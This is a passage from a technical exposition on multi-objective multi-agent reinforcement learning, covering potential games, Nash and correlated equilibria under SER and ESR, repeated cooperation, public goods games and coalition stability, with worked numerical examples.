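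One of their examples is the *perturbed Markov team game*, in which an agent's reward at each step is a common team reward plus a personal term of size at most κ. Agents with linear utilities and a shared reward vector R fit this description, because

wᵢ·R = w̄·R + (wᵢ − w̄)·R.

For such games, Guo and colleagues prove that α ≤ 2κ/(1 − γ)². With κ = 0.1 and a discount factor γ of 0.99, this bound is 2,000, although a team reward of one per step adds up to only 100. They note that their bound can be loose and report numerical estimates of α that grow much more slowly with γ. A more direct argument gives a tighter bound of 20 in this example. The personal terms add up to at most κ/(1 − γ) in either direction over a whole run, so a change of policy can shift their total by at most 2κ/(1 − γ).

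Their results on learning bound the *Nash regret*, the largest gain any agent could get by deviating, averaged over the rounds of training. When N agents all adjust their policies by a form of gradient ascent for T rounds, the regret is at most a multiple of (C/T + N²α)^¼, where C is a constant. Longer training shrinks the first term but not the second. The proof assumes that the agents know the exact long-run values of their actions.

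In one of their experiments, which estimates these values from samples, 16 players vote on a project that goes ahead if enough of them approve. If it does, everyone gets a payoff of 1, and each player also has private gains and costs. Nearly all the players learn to approve when excitement about the project is high. This is encouraging, but it is only weak evidence about small differences, because one player's private bonus is as large as the team's payoff.

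*High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (Etesami, 2026) drops the assumption of exact values. Each agent sees the state and its own realised costs, but not the others' actions, and all agents learn at the same time. If they hold their policies fixed while collecting samples, the part of the regret that training can remove shrinks roughly as T^(−1/4) after T steps, with high probability. If they update after every step, it shrinks roughly as T^(−2/15), so halving it takes about 180 times as many steps. Terms for α and for errors in the agents' estimates remain. The result also requires the agents to keep visiting every state.

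In general, learning after every step can amplify the effect of α. Etesami shows that α is merely added to the bound when the potential is the discounted total of some per-step reward. This suits shared-vector teams, since w̄·V is the discounted total of w̄·R, but the agents also need usable estimates of how their actions change the potential.

*Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (2026) covers agents with only local observations, under the narrower condition that each agent influences only its own part of the state. A team whose members jointly change the same state does not meet this condition. If the underlying game has a potential, the version in which agents remember only their last few observations nearly has one, and the paper gives an explicit bound on the error.

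### Choosing better reference weights

The deviation bound used the average weights, but its derivation works for any reference weights, and some choices are much better than others. *NePPO* (Kalanther, Bharvirkar and colleagues, 2026) gives a two-player game with four outcomes, whose payoffs we can write as a shared vector with one entry per player.

| | Player 2 chooses B₁ | Player 2 chooses B₂ |
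|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses A₁ | (1, 1) | (1, 0.5) |
| Player 1 chooses A₂ | (0.5, 1.75) | (0, 2) |

Each player cares only about its own entry, so their weights are as far apart as they can be. Under the average weights, the best outcome is (0.5, 1.75), which has the highest sum, but player 1 can then gain 0.5 by switching to A₁. If the reference weights put more than 0.6 on player 1's entry, the best outcome is (1, 1), where the total payoff is 0.25 lower but neither player wants to deviate.

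The NePPO algorithm searches for such a reference. It trains the agents as a team on a candidate potential, estimates how much each could gain by deviating, and adjusts the candidate to reduce the largest gain. In the small game, it settled on a weight of about 0.75 for player 1. In a pursuit game with six agents, the largest gain from deviating was about 11, compared with 24 for agents trained separately and 52 for agents trained on the sum of their rewards. These gains were estimated by training one agent against the others, so better deviations may exist. Kalanther and colleagues have not yet proved that the training converges.

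### The shape of the attainable value vectors

How much a given difference in weights matters depends on which value vectors the team can reach. In each of three invented environments with two objectives, the team can reach (10, 0) and (0, 10). In the first, it can also reach any point on the straight line between them. In the second, it can also reach any point on a quarter circle of radius 10. In the third, its only other option is (7, 7). The team adopts the balanced policy, which is best for equal weights in all three. The table shows how far this policy falls short of an agent's favourite.

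| Agent's weight on its favoured objective | Straight line, (5, 5) | Quarter circle, (7.07, 7.07) | Corner, (7, 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 3.00 | 1.18 | 1.00 |

An agent can gain no more than these shortfalls by deviating, because a deviation can at best produce its favourite vector. On the straight line, the loss grows in proportion to the difference in weights. On the circle, any difference produces some disagreement, but the loss grows roughly with the square of the difference, so small differences cause almost no loss. At the corner, differences cause no loss up to a weight of 0.7.

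The delivery firm also has a corner, but it is shallow. The straight line between (15, −10) and (−10, 15) passes through (2.5, 2.5), and mutual cooperation at (3, 3) lies 0.5 beyond it on each objective. For a symmetric corner like this, the largest weight an agent can put on one objective without preferring an extreme point to the corner is 0.5 plus this distance divided by the span of the trade-off, which here is 0.5 + 0.5/25 = 0.52. For the corner at (7, 7), it is 0.5 + 2/10 = 0.7.

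Whether a difference in preference matters therefore depends as much on the rewards the options offer as on the size of the difference. If mutual cooperation in the firm gave (3.5, 3.5) instead of (3, 3), the threshold would rise to 0.54, and the agents' weights could be twice as far apart.

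## Joint policies that no single agent would abandon

When no joint policy is every agent's favourite, a team can still settle on a Nash equilibrium, a joint policy from which no agent gains by deviating on its own. With vector rewards, an agent's gain can depend on whether it averages the rewards before or after applying its utility function, so the definition has two versions.

Write πᵢ for agent i's policy, π₋ᵢ for the other agents' policies and ρ for the return vector. A joint policy is a Nash equilibrium under SER if, for every agent i and every alternative policy πᵢ′,

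uᵢ(E[ρ | πᵢ, π₋ᵢ]) ≥ uᵢ(E[ρ | πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ]),

and under ESR if

E[uᵢ(ρ) | πᵢ, π₋ᵢ] ≥ E[uᵢ(ρ) | πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ].

The alternatives include policies that choose actions at random. In a one-shot game under ESR, we can ignore these when we test for an equilibrium, because the value of a random mixture is the average of its actions' values, which is never more than the best of them. Under SER, a mixture can be worth more than any of its actions. For example, the friend who judges holidays by their weaker side preferred a coin toss between the village and the old city to either destination.

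### Where an equilibrium always exists

A one-shot game with finitely many agents and actions always has a Nash equilibrium under ESR. *A utility-based analysis of equilibria in multi-objective normal form games* (Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues, 2020) proves this by applying each agent's utility function to the vector in every cell of the payoff table, which leaves an ordinary game with one number per agent in each cell. John Nash proved in 1951 that every finite game of this kind has at least one equilibrium, though the agents may have to randomise.

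Agents with preference weights have the same guarantee under SER, because the two criteria are equivalent when utility is linear. Ana and Ben, and the two delivery agents, therefore have at least one stable joint policy, whatever their weights.

The argument extends to games with a fixed number of steps. *Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives* finds an equilibrium for the last step in every state, includes its value in the payoff for the step before, and works backwards. Its version of ESR applies the utility function to each step's reward and sums the results. For non-linear utility, this differs from applying the function to the return of the whole run. Backward reasoning still works with the whole-run version if the agents can remember the rewards they have collected so far.

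### A game that never settles

Two agents each pick 0, 1 or 2, and both receive the vector (4 − m, m), where m is the sum of their numbers. Agent 1's utility is the sum of the squares of the two entries, so Agent 1 prefers lopsided vectors. Agent 2's utility is their product, so Agent 2 prefers balanced ones. Both functions are monotonically increasing when rewards are non-negative. Apart from the names of the actions, this is the game that Rădulescu and colleagues use to prove that an equilibrium may not exist under SER.

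Suppose both agents start at 1 and take turns switching to their best response.

| Change | Numbers picked | Shared vector | Agent 1's utility | Agent 2's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 and 1 | (2, 2) | 8 | 4 |
| Agent 1 switches to 0 | 0 and 1 | (3, 1) | 10 | 3 |
| Agent 2 switches to 2 | 0 and 2 | (2, 2) | 8 | 4 |
| Agent 1 switches to 2 | 2 and 2 | (0, 4) | 16 | 0 |
| Agent 2 switches to 0 | 2 and 0 | (2, 2) | 8 | 4 |
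| Agent 1 switches to 0 | 0 and 0 | (4, 0) | 16 | 0 |
| Agent 2 switches to 2 | 0 and 2 | (2, 2) | 8 | 4 |

The last row repeats the third, so the agents go round forever.

Randomising doesn't help. Let μ be the expected total of the two numbers. The average vector is (4 − μ, μ), and the utilities under SER are

u₁ = 8 + 2(μ − 2)² and u₂ = 4 − (μ − 2)².

Agent 2 wants μ to be 2, and it can always achieve this by setting its own average to 2 minus agent 1's. Agent 1 wants μ to be as far from 2 as possible. It can always move μ at least 1 away from 2 by picking 0 when agent 2's average is at most 1 and picking 2 otherwise. An equilibrium would require μ to equal 2 and also be at least 1 away from 2, so no equilibrium exists.

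The utilities always satisfy u₁ + 2u₂ = 16, so the two agents are complete opponents even though they share every reward. Complete opposition alone does not prevent an equilibrium. Rock-paper-scissors has one because players can protect themselves by being unpredictable. But if agent 1 picks 0 half the time and 2 half the time here, its average is 1, and it loses the lopsided vector it wanted.

Under ESR, the same coin toss is part of an equilibrium. Agent 2 always picks 1 and agent 1 tosses a coin to choose between 0 and 2, so each round gives (3, 1) or (1, 3). In either case, agent 1's utility is 10 and agent 2's is 3. If agent 2 switched to 0 or 2, its average utility would fall to 2.

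Rădulescu and her co-authors also let learning agents play the game 10,000 times in each of 100 trials. Each agent estimated the average vector for each of its actions and computed its best mixture under SER. The agents never settled, and mostly cycled among the pairs 2 and 0, 0 and 2, and 1 and 1, all of which give (2, 2), agent 2's favourite.

### Which utility functions guarantee an equilibrium

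The problem in this game is that Agent 1 prefers either extreme to a mixture of them. *On Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games With Vectorial Payoffs* proves that a finite one-shot game has an equilibrium under SER if every agent's utility function is continuous and *quasiconcave*. A function is quasiconcave if a mixture of two vectors is never worse than the worse of the two. Informally, such an agent favours a reasonable result on every objective over an extreme result on one.

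The proof treats each randomised policy as a single choice from a continuum, so the game becomes a continuous game with scalar payoffs. An older theorem guarantees an equilibrium in continuous games where each player's payoff is quasiconcave in its own choice. Quasiconcave utility functions satisfy this condition because mixing policies mixes their average reward vectors in the same proportions.

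The friend who judges a holiday by the lower of its two scores meets the condition, and so does agent 2. A friend who sees no value in a holiday over budget does not meet it, because her utility jumps at the budget limit. The theorem does not settle her case, because its condition is sufficient but not necessary.

Convexity, the opposite property, gives no such guarantee. The paper's counterexample has two agents with the same utility function, the sum of squares, but different reward vectors. If two agents share both a reward vector and a continuous utility function, the joint policy that maximises that function is always an equilibrium. A shared-reward game can therefore lack an equilibrium only if the agents' utility functions differ or are discontinuous.

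Equilibria under the two criteria can also differ when both exist. In one of the paper's examples, the agents share both the reward vector and the utility function, yet no joint policy is an equilibrium under both criteria. Under ESR, both agents always choose action A, and each gets a utility of 0.1. Under SER, one agent always chooses A and the other chooses it 55% of the time, and each gets a utility of 0.3025. If an engineer converted such a game into a table of single numbers, the table would give a stable joint policy for agents that care about single runs but would mislead agents that care about averages.

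The conversion is safe for equilibria in which no agent randomises if all utility functions are *quasiconvex*, meaning that a mixture of two vectors is never better than the better of the two. These equilibria are then the same under SER and ESR, and also when some agents use one criterion and some the other. Linear functions are both quasiconvex and quasiconcave.

Röpke and colleagues guarantee that an equilibrium exists for all continuous utility functions by allowing agents to randomise over policies as well as over actions. In the game above, agent 1 would toss a coin once and then pick 0 forever or 2 forever, while agent 2 always picks 1. Either result gives a lopsided average, worth 10 to agent 1 and 3 to agent 2. This works only if agent 2 does not find out how the coin landed. After a few rounds it would know, and could switch to the opposite number.

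### Recommendations from a mediator

Agents can sometimes do better with a mediator, which draws a joint action from a distribution that everyone knows and tells each agent only its own action. The distribution is a *correlated equilibrium* if no agent gains by disobeying while the others obey. Every Nash equilibrium of an ordinary game is also a correlated equilibrium with independent recommendations.

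The delivery firm benefits from a mediator when each agent puts weight 0.54 on its favoured objective, which makes their interaction a game of chicken. If the agents randomise independently in equilibrium, each gets 2.25 on average. If a mediator instead chooses with equal probability among mutual cooperation, a lone defection by agent 1 and a lone defection by agent 2, each gets (3 + 3.5 + 1.5)/3 ≈ 2.67 on average.

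An agent told to defect knows that the other will cooperate, so it expects 3.5 from obeying and 3 from disobeying. An agent told to cooperate thinks the other is equally likely to cooperate or defect, so it expects 2.25 either way and has no reason to disobey. At a weight of 0.6, though, the mediator is useless, because each agent does better by defecting whatever it is told.

Under ESR, this theory applies unchanged. Under SER, Rădulescu and colleagues distinguish two cases. In the *single-signal* case, a recommendation lasts for many decisions, as when an electricity price holds for an hour and appliances decide every ten minutes whether to run. Each agent then applies its utility function to the average reward vector it expects given its signal. In the *multi-signal* case, recommendations change every round, and each agent averages the reward vectors over all recommendations before applying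 its utility function.

For the number-picking game, they propose telling agent 2 to pick 1 every time, and agent 1 to pick 0 with probability 0.75 and 2 with probability 0.25. They show that in the single-signal case neither agent gains by switching to another number. But agent 2 can gain by randomising. If it obeys, the average vector is (2.5, 1.5), which it values at 3.75. If it picks 1 and 2 equally often, the average is (2, 2), which it values at 4. The example works if agent 1 is instead told to pick 0 and 2 with equal probability. Agent 2 then already expects (2, 2) by obeying, and agent 1 gets 10 whichever number it is told to pick. Their conclusion that a single-signal correlated equilibrium can exist where no Nash equilibrium does therefore still holds.

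In the multi-signal case, agent 1 would average its own signals, get (2, 2), and prefer to ignore them. The game has no correlated equilibrium of this kind.

Their learning agents behaved accordingly. They followed the uneven recommendations for 500 rounds and then chose freely for 9,500. In the single-signal case, they returned to the recommendations as they explored less, and in the multi-signal case they drifted away. Agent 2 could choose mixtures, so it is a little surprising that it stayed with 1 in the single-signal case. Perhaps it had too little experience of the other numbers to value them correctly.

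### Choosing among several equilibria

Most of the examples so far have had too few equilibria, but having too many is also a problem, even for agents with identical preferences. Suppose two friends agree completely and, like Ana's and Ben's agents, lose the holiday unless both book the same place. Any matching pair of bookings is again an equilibrium. If the friends can't talk and each picks at random between two equally good resorts, they lose the holiday half the time. With five such resorts, they lose it 80% of the time.

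*Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives* uses a training procedure in which all agents receive the same single reward during exploration, for visiting parts of the environment that are still uncertain. Some equilibria of this common-payoff game could leave much of the environment unexplored, so the procedure picks the best joint action centrally. The agents could do the same without a central controller if they shared all their observations and broke ties by the same rule.

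Agents with different preferences can also disagree about which equilibrium is better. Rădulescu and colleagues study a game in which the agents share a reward vector and each has three actions, L, M and R. The utilities are again the sum of squares and the product.

| | Agent 2 chooses L | Agent 2 chooses M | Agent 2 chooses R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 chooses L | (4, 1) | (1, 2) | (2, 1) |
| Agent 1 chooses M | (3, 1) | (3, 2) | (1, 2) |
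| Agent 1 chooses R | (1, 2) | (2, 1) | (1, 3) |

Under ESR, the three joint actions on the diagonal are equilibria. Agent 1's utilities for them are 17, 13 and 10, and agent 2's are 4, 6 and 3, so agent 1 prefers the first and agent 2 prefers the second. The third is the worst of the three for both agents, but it is still an equilibrium because either agent would lose utility by switching to another action on its own.

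Rădulescu and her co-authors say that the same three cells are equilibria under SER. Strictly, only the middle one is, because agent 2 can do slightly better than the other two by randomising. When agent 1 chooses L, for example, agent 2 can raise its utility from 4 to about 4.08 by choosing M one time in six. Gains this small may not affect what an agent learns. In the experiments, agents without recommendations ended up in one of the three cells about 95% of the time, and least often in the one they both disliked.

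A shared signal from a mediator, recommending each of the first two diagonal cells half the time, raised average utilities from 13.98 to 14.99 for agent 1 and from 4.38 to 5 for agent 2. For Ana and Ben, a similar coin toss between the Coast and the City would avoid mismatched bookings and give Ana 5.55 and Ben 5.1. But both would do better by always booking the Town, which gives each of them 5.8. Agents should therefore compare a fair lottery between their two favourites with the other equilibria.

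Agents can also try to predict one another. Rădulescu summarises experiments in which agents estimated their opponents' policies from the frequencies of past actions. This brought significant benefits in a game with equilibria, but in a game without any it made no difference at best and sometimes lowered utility. Announcing an action or policy in advance is another way to coordinate. In *Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Systems*, Röpke (2023) reports that self-interested agents that took turns committing in this way cycled between two policies, one for leading and one for following. Röpke also reports that such a cycle can be an equilibrium.

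### Repeated play

Cooperation that is unstable in a single round can become stable when the same agents interact repeatedly. In the delivery firm example with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, mutual cooperation gives each agent a utility of 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 5. Suppose the agents face this decision every month, and each values next month's utility at a fraction δ of this month's.

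Both agents adopt the rule "cooperate until someone defects, then defect forever". An agent that keeps to it gets

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

An agent that defects now gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, for a total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Following the rule is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, or δ ≥ 0.5. The threat is credible because mutual defection is an equilibrium of the single round, so neither agent gains by being the only one to stop punishing.

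The same calculation shows how the patience required depends on how much the agents' preferences differ. If each agent puts weight *a* on its favoured objective, a lone defector gets 25a − 10, and the condition becomes δ ≥ (25a − 13)/(25a − 11) for a ≥ 0.56.

| Weight on favoured objective | Smallest δ that sustains cooperation |
|---|---|
| 0.56 | 0.33 |
| 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 1.00 | 0.86 |

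In a single round, cooperation in this firm fails once the weight exceeds 0.52, but patient agents can sustain it over repeated rounds, even if each cares about only one objective.

Agents can retaliate only if they notice defections. A shared reward vector helps because every agent sees the same result. In the delivery firm, agents can tell from the vector (15, −10) that agent 1 defected alone. With 100 agents and two scores, they may be able to tell that somebody defected but not who. If results also depend on luck, cooperation enforced by permanent retaliation is fragile, because agents can mistake a bad month for a defection. If that happens once in 50 rounds, cooperation will last 50 rounds on average and then end permanently.

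Milder punishments let the agents recover from such accidents. If the agents return to cooperation after two rounds of mutual defection, a defector gains 2 now and loses 2 in each of the next two rounds. This deters defection when δ + δ² ≥ 1, which holds when δ is about 0.62 or higher.

Cooperation also requires that the agents not know which round will be the last. If both know that it is the tenth, neither has a reason to cooperate in that round. Nothing they do in the ninth round can then affect the tenth, so they defect in the ninth too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. We can interpret δ partly as the probability that another round follows.

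Repeating the game adds equilibria but does not determine which one the agents will play. Defecting in every round remains an equilibrium however patient the agents are. When δ is at least 0.85, so is an unfair pattern in which both agents cooperate in odd rounds and agent 1 defects alone in even rounds, with permanent mutual defection as the punishment for any departure. Agent 1 averages 4 and agent 2 only 1.5, but agent 2 would get just 1 per round under mutual defection. Agent 2 cares more about safety, yet by keeping to the pattern it helps sustain average scores for the firm of 9 for speed and −3.5 for safety, which make the firm less safe than last year.

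### Public goods games with different attitudes to risk

In a *public goods game*, each player has some coins and either contributes them to a common pool or keeps them. The game multiplies the pool by a factor f and divides it equally among all players, including those who contributed nothing. With four players, each contributed coin returns f/4 coins to its contributor. The game is a dilemma when f is between 1 and 4, because contributing benefits the group but leaves the contributor with fewer coins. When f is above 4, contributing also benefits the contributor, and when f is below 1, it reduces the group's total.

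In 2024, Orzan, Acar and colleagues, in *Learning in Multi-Objective Public Goods Games with Non-Linear Utilities*, split each player's reward into two objectives, its share of the pool and the coins it kept. The utility function is

uᵢ = (total share of the pool)^βᵢ + (total coins kept),

which they apply to expected returns, as SER requires. They call agents with β below 1 risk-averse and agents with β above 1 risk-seeking, because the exponent bends the value of the uncertain, collective part.

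Changing β can change the game's equilibria. Suppose two players have four coins each, f = 0.5, so the pool loses half its value, and β = 3. If both contribute, each gets a share of 2, worth 2³ = 8. If both keep their coins, each gets 4. If only one contributes, that player gets 1 and the other gets 1³ + 4 = 5. Both contributing and both keeping are therefore equilibria, and a player should contribute only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to contribute. With β = 1, keeping the coins is better whatever the other player does.

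For the learning experiments, the researchers trained a population of 20 agents, each with its own neural network that estimated future rewards separately for the two objectives. In each training round, they drew f at random between 0.5 and 6.5 and selected four agents to play ten consecutive games. The agents saw the value of f, sometimes with added noise, and the other players' previous actions. The researchers ran 20 repetitions of every condition, each lasting 20,000 training rounds.

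| Agents' exponents | Cooperation when agents see f exactly |
|---|---|
| All 1 | Defection when f is below 1, partial cooperation between 1 and 4, cooperation above 4 |
| All 0.5 | Strong shift towards defection for every f, including above 4 |
| All 2 or more | Much more cooperation for every f; no convergence either way at β = 2 and f = 0.5 |
| Varied around 1, standard deviation 0.5 | Defection at f = 0.5 and 1.5; cooperation no longer stable at 3.5 and 6.5 |
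| Varied around 1, standard deviation 2 or 3 | More cooperation on average as the spread grows |

Noise in the observed f increased cooperation in the games where defection is individually better. It made no difference in the games where contributing is individually better when the agents' exponents varied. Orzan and colleagues attribute the increase to the agents learning on a range of games at once. This makes sense because an agent that cannot tell a dilemma from a game with f above 4 may apply cooperative behavior learned in one to the other.

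Raising β changes agents' attitude to risk, but it also makes them care more about the collective objective relative to their own coins. Even without uncertainty, a collective return of 9 is worth 3 to an agent with β = 0.5, 9 with β = 1 and 81 with β = 2. This greater weight on the collective objective could alone explain much of the extra cooperation.

The mixed populations have a similar problem. Their exponents, β, come from a normal distribution with a mean of 1, so a wider spread produces more extreme agents on both sides. The share of agents with β above 2 rises from about 2% at a standard deviation of 0.5 to 37% at 3. Unless the draws were cut off at zero, the share with negative β, who lose utility as the pool grows, rises by the same amount. The experiments show that a population's average preference does not determine how much it cooperates, but they do not isolate the effect of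 diversity.

The players in this game also don't fully share a reward vector. All four active players receive the same first entry, but the second counts only a player's own coins, which creates the temptation to free-ride. To make the vector shared, we would need five entries, one for the pool and one for each player's coins, and every player would put zero weight on the other three players' coins. If the second entry were instead the total coins that all players kept, players with the same β would have a common payoff and free-riding would no longer bring a private advantage. The experiments therefore concern selfish agents with one interest in common and do not test agents like Ana and Ben, who share every objective.

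### Learning equilibria before the preferences are known

The experiments in *Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives* (2025) test whether agents can learn stable policies for weights they receive only after training. The method first explores the environment to build a model of its transitions and reward vectors. It then uses that model to compute an equilibrium for any linear weights, with one weight vector per agent, without collecting more data.

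With enough exploration, the result is very likely to be an approximate Nash equilibrium for all possible weights at once. The exploration needed grows with the number of joint actions, so it can become very large for big teams. The guarantee also assumes a solver that finds exact equilibria. If there are several, the solver may return only one, so the problem of choosing among them remains.

The tests used four small environments, each with two agents and two objectives. In one, two predators share the reward for catching prey, but each is penalized for its own movement. In another, two controllers run neighbouring traffic lights and balance throughput against fairness between queues. For 60 randomly chosen pairs of weights in each of ten training runs, the researchers searched for each agent's best deviation from the learned joint policy.

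Their method left the smallest average gain from deviating in all four environments, and also gave the highest average utility. These environments contain valuable states that are hard to find, such as a distant stag worth ten times as much as the small prey nearby. The full method reached such states in 30 to 48% of training episodes, while methods without its exploration bonus did so in fewer than 0.05%. When the researchers made these states easy to reach, the method's advantage disappeared.

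A joint policy can therefore look stable during training only because no agent has discovered the better alternative. However, as in the public goods game, the agents did not share their whole reward vectors, so the instability in these tests reflects differences in both weights and rewards.

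## Whether a team holds together when agents may leave

So far, the agents have belonged to one fixed team. If some of them can leave and work without the rest, agreeing on the team's best joint policy is no longer enough to keep the team together, because a smaller group may earn a reward vector that its members prefer.

The *multi-criteria coalition formation game* of Igarashi and Roijers is a simple model of this choice. A *coalition* is any group of agents, including a single agent or the whole team. All members of a coalition S receive the same vector q(S), and each member i values it with its own utility function uᵢ. The agents divide themselves into coalitions, and each agent belongs to exactly one.

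Rădulescu and colleagues suggest treating q(S) as the result of a longer decision problem in which the members of S have already made a binding agreement about how to act. The model assumes that the agents can predict this vector exactly and that it doesn't depend on what the other coalitions do. Two delivery firms competing for the same customers would violate the second assumption.

### Three kinds of stability

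Let ψ be a division of the agents into coalitions, and let ψ(i) be the coalition that contains agent i. Definitions of stability differ in who may move and who must consent to the move.

- ψ is *core stable* if no group of agents would all gain by forming a coalition of their own. That is, no coalition S has uᵢ(q(S)) > uᵢ(q(ψ(i))) for every i in S.
- ψ is *Nash stable* if no agent would gain by moving alone, either to another existing coalition or out on its own. That is, uᵢ(q(S ∪ {i})) ≤ uᵢ(q(ψ(i))) for every agent i and every other coalition S in ψ, and also when S is empty.
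- ψ is *individually stable* if every move that an agent would gain from is one that some member of the receiving coalition would veto. A member j of S vetoes the move if it would lose by it, so that uⱼ(q(S ∪ {i})) < uⱼ(q(S)).

Every Nash-stable division is individually stable, because no agent wants to move and so there are no moves for others to veto. Core stability doesn't imply Nash stability, although the survey presents the three notions as running from strong to weak, with core stability the strongest. Suppose two agents have the same utility function, and agent 1 is worth 0 alone, agent 2 is worth 10 alone, and the pair is worth 5. Working apart is core stable because agent 2 won't agree to work together. It is not Nash stable, because agent 1 would like to join agent 2 and, under Nash stability, doesn't need agent 2's permission. Working together isn't Nash stable either, because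 agent 2 would leave.

A Nash-stable division may not exist even when all the agents want the same thing. Core stability and individual stability are more natural tests for agents that sign contracts, because nobody can join a contract without the other parties' consent.

### Why equal weights guarantee a stable division

If all agents have the same preference weights w, all members of a coalition S value it equally, at w·q(S). We can then build a stable division by forming the coalition with the highest value, choosing the largest one if there is a tie, and repeating this with the remaining agents until nobody is left.

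The result is core stable because every possible breakaway group has a member with no reason to leave, namely the one who was placed in a coalition earliest. When that agent's coalition formed, all the members of the breakaway group were still available, so the procedure could have chosen that group instead. It chose a coalition that was at least as good for the agent.

The division is also individually stable. An agent can't gain by joining a coalition that formed after its own, by the same reasoning. If it tries to join one that formed earlier, the members will refuse, because adding this agent was an option at the time and would have lowered the coalition's value. (If it had left the value unchanged, the tie rule would have picked the larger coalition.)

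Equal weights guarantee that the splitting eventually ends, but not that the whole team stays together. If two of three agents earn more as a pair than all three earn together, the two leave, and the third can't stop them.

The argument also works for many teams with unequal weights. Core stability follows if, at each step, some coalition is the favourite of all its members among the coalitions still available.

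### Three couriers who keep changing partners

This guarantee disappears when agents have different weights. Rădulescu and colleagues report a theorem by Igarashi and Roijers that holds even with just two objectives and linear utilities. However small a limit we set on the difference between any two agents' weights, some game within that limit has neither a core-stable nor an individually stable division.

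In an invented example, three couriers named Dana, Eli and Fay care about speed and safety. Dana gives speed a weight of 0.6, Eli 0.5 and Fay 0.4. They can work alone, in pairs or all together.

| Coalition | Shared vector (speed, safety) | Dana's utility | Eli's utility | Fay's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana and Eli | (10, 2) | 6.8 | 6.0 | – |
| Dana and Fay | (2, 10) | 5.2 | – | 6.8 |
| Eli and Fay | (6, 7) | – | 6.5 | 6.6 |
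| Any courier alone | (3, 3) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| All three | (2, 2) | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Suppose Dana and Eli start as partners. Eli gets 6.0 with Dana and would get 6.5 with Fay, who is alone and glad to accept, so he switches. Fay then gets 6.6 with Eli and would get 6.8 with Dana, who is now alone, so Fay leaves him for Dana. Dana gets 5.2 with Fay and would get 6.8 with Eli, so she goes back to him and the cycle starts again.

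The two remaining divisions are also unstable. If all three couriers work alone, any two gain by pairing up, and if all three work together, each would rather be alone. Every move in the cycle benefits both the courier who moves and the courier who accepts, so none of the five divisions is core stable, individually stable or Nash stable.

The cycle can occur even when two of the agents have the same weight on speed. It occurs whenever Dana's weight is between 1/2 and 7/8, Eli's is between 1/8 and 5/9, and Fay's is below 3/7, so Eli and Fay could both have a weight of 0.4. With a weight above 7/8, Dana would rather work alone than with Fay, and with a weight below 1/8, Eli would rather work alone than with Dana. If Fay's weight is above 3/7, she prefers Eli to Dana, so Eli and Fay are each other's favourite partners and the cycle ends.

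The same cycle can appear even when the weights are arbitrarily close together. If the three weights on speed are 0.5 + e, 0.5 and 0.5 − e, and Eli and Fay's vector becomes (6, 6 + 10e), the cycle appears for any e between 0 and 0.3. With e = 0.01, Dana prefers Eli by 6.08 to 5.92, Eli prefers Fay by 6.05 to 6.00, and Fay prefers Dana by 6.08 to about 6.05.

As stated in the survey, the theorem covers any positive number of agents, but it can't hold for one or two. A single agent has no one else to join. Two agents can work together if at least one gains and neither loses, and work apart otherwise. In either case, the result is both core stable and individually stable. The courier example shows that the theorem holds for three agents. For larger numbers, we can add outsiders who earn (3, 3) alone and reduce the reward of any coalition they join to (0, 0). These outsiders stay on their own,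 so the situation of the three couriers doesn't change.

The couriers' trouble arises partly because they do so badly as a team of three. If all three together earned (6.5, 6.5) instead of (2, 2), the team would hold together. Dana would still prefer to work with Eli alone, for 6.8, but Eli would refuse because he would get only 6.0. Fay would prefer to work with Dana, who would refuse for the same reason. Eli and Fay wouldn't leave as a pair either, because Eli would still get 6.5.

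The whole team is core stable if every smaller group has at least one member who gains nothing by leaving with it. The simplest case is when the whole team's reward vector is at least as high on every objective as any smaller group's. If the agents' utility functions are monotonically increasing, none of them then gains by leaving, whatever their weights.

### How much there is to gain by leaving

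Rădulescu and colleagues take the theorem to mean that contract negotiations "could go on forever", with agents switching coalitions before anyone signs. That is right if agents will move for any gain, however small. But when e = 0.01, Fay gains only about 0.03 on a utility of 6.05 by leaving Eli, so a little trouble in changing partners would be enough to make her stay.

This is true more generally. Suppose we run the procedure that worked for equal weights with the agents' average weights w̄, so that each step forms the coalition with the highest w̄·q(S). Suppose also that a group T wants to break away from the resulting division. Let i be a member of T who was assigned to a coalition earliest, and let Δ = q(T) − q(ψ(i)) be the change in the vector that i receives.

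Every agent in T was available when ψ(i) formed, so w̄·q(ψ(i)) ≥ w̄·q(T), and therefore w̄·Δ ≤ 0. The bound on deviating within a fixed team followed from the same inequality, so it applies here too. Agent i gains at most ‖wᵢ − w̄‖₁ × maxₖ |Δₖ|, the distance between its weights and the average weights times the largest difference in any objective.

Every breakaway group therefore has at least one member who gains no more than this bound. If the penalty for leaving exceeds the bound for every agent, no group will break away.

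For the couriers with weights of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, the average weights are (0.5, 0.5). Eli and Fay's vector is worth 6.5 under these weights, and each other pair's is worth 6, so the procedure pairs Eli with Fay and leaves Dana alone. The only group that wants to break away is Dana and Fay. Fay's weights differ from the average by 0.1 on each objective, or 0.2 in total, and her vector would change by (−4, 3), where the largest change is 4. The bound on her gain is therefore 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, but she actually gains 0.2. The division holds if changing partners costs more than 0.2. Dana and Eli's partnership would need a cost of at least 0.5 to survive, and Dana and Fay's at least 1.6, so the pair chosen under the average weights is also the easiest to keep together.

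A similar argument covers agents that move one at a time. If an agent joins a coalition that formed after its own, it gains at most the bound. If the coalition formed earlier, the newcomer may gain a lot, but each existing member gains at most its own version of the bound by accepting, so a small penalty for admitting someone is enough to make them refuse.

When agents have nearly equal preferences, exact stability may therefore be impossible, but agents would gain very little by leaving unless the coalitions' vectors are very far apart.

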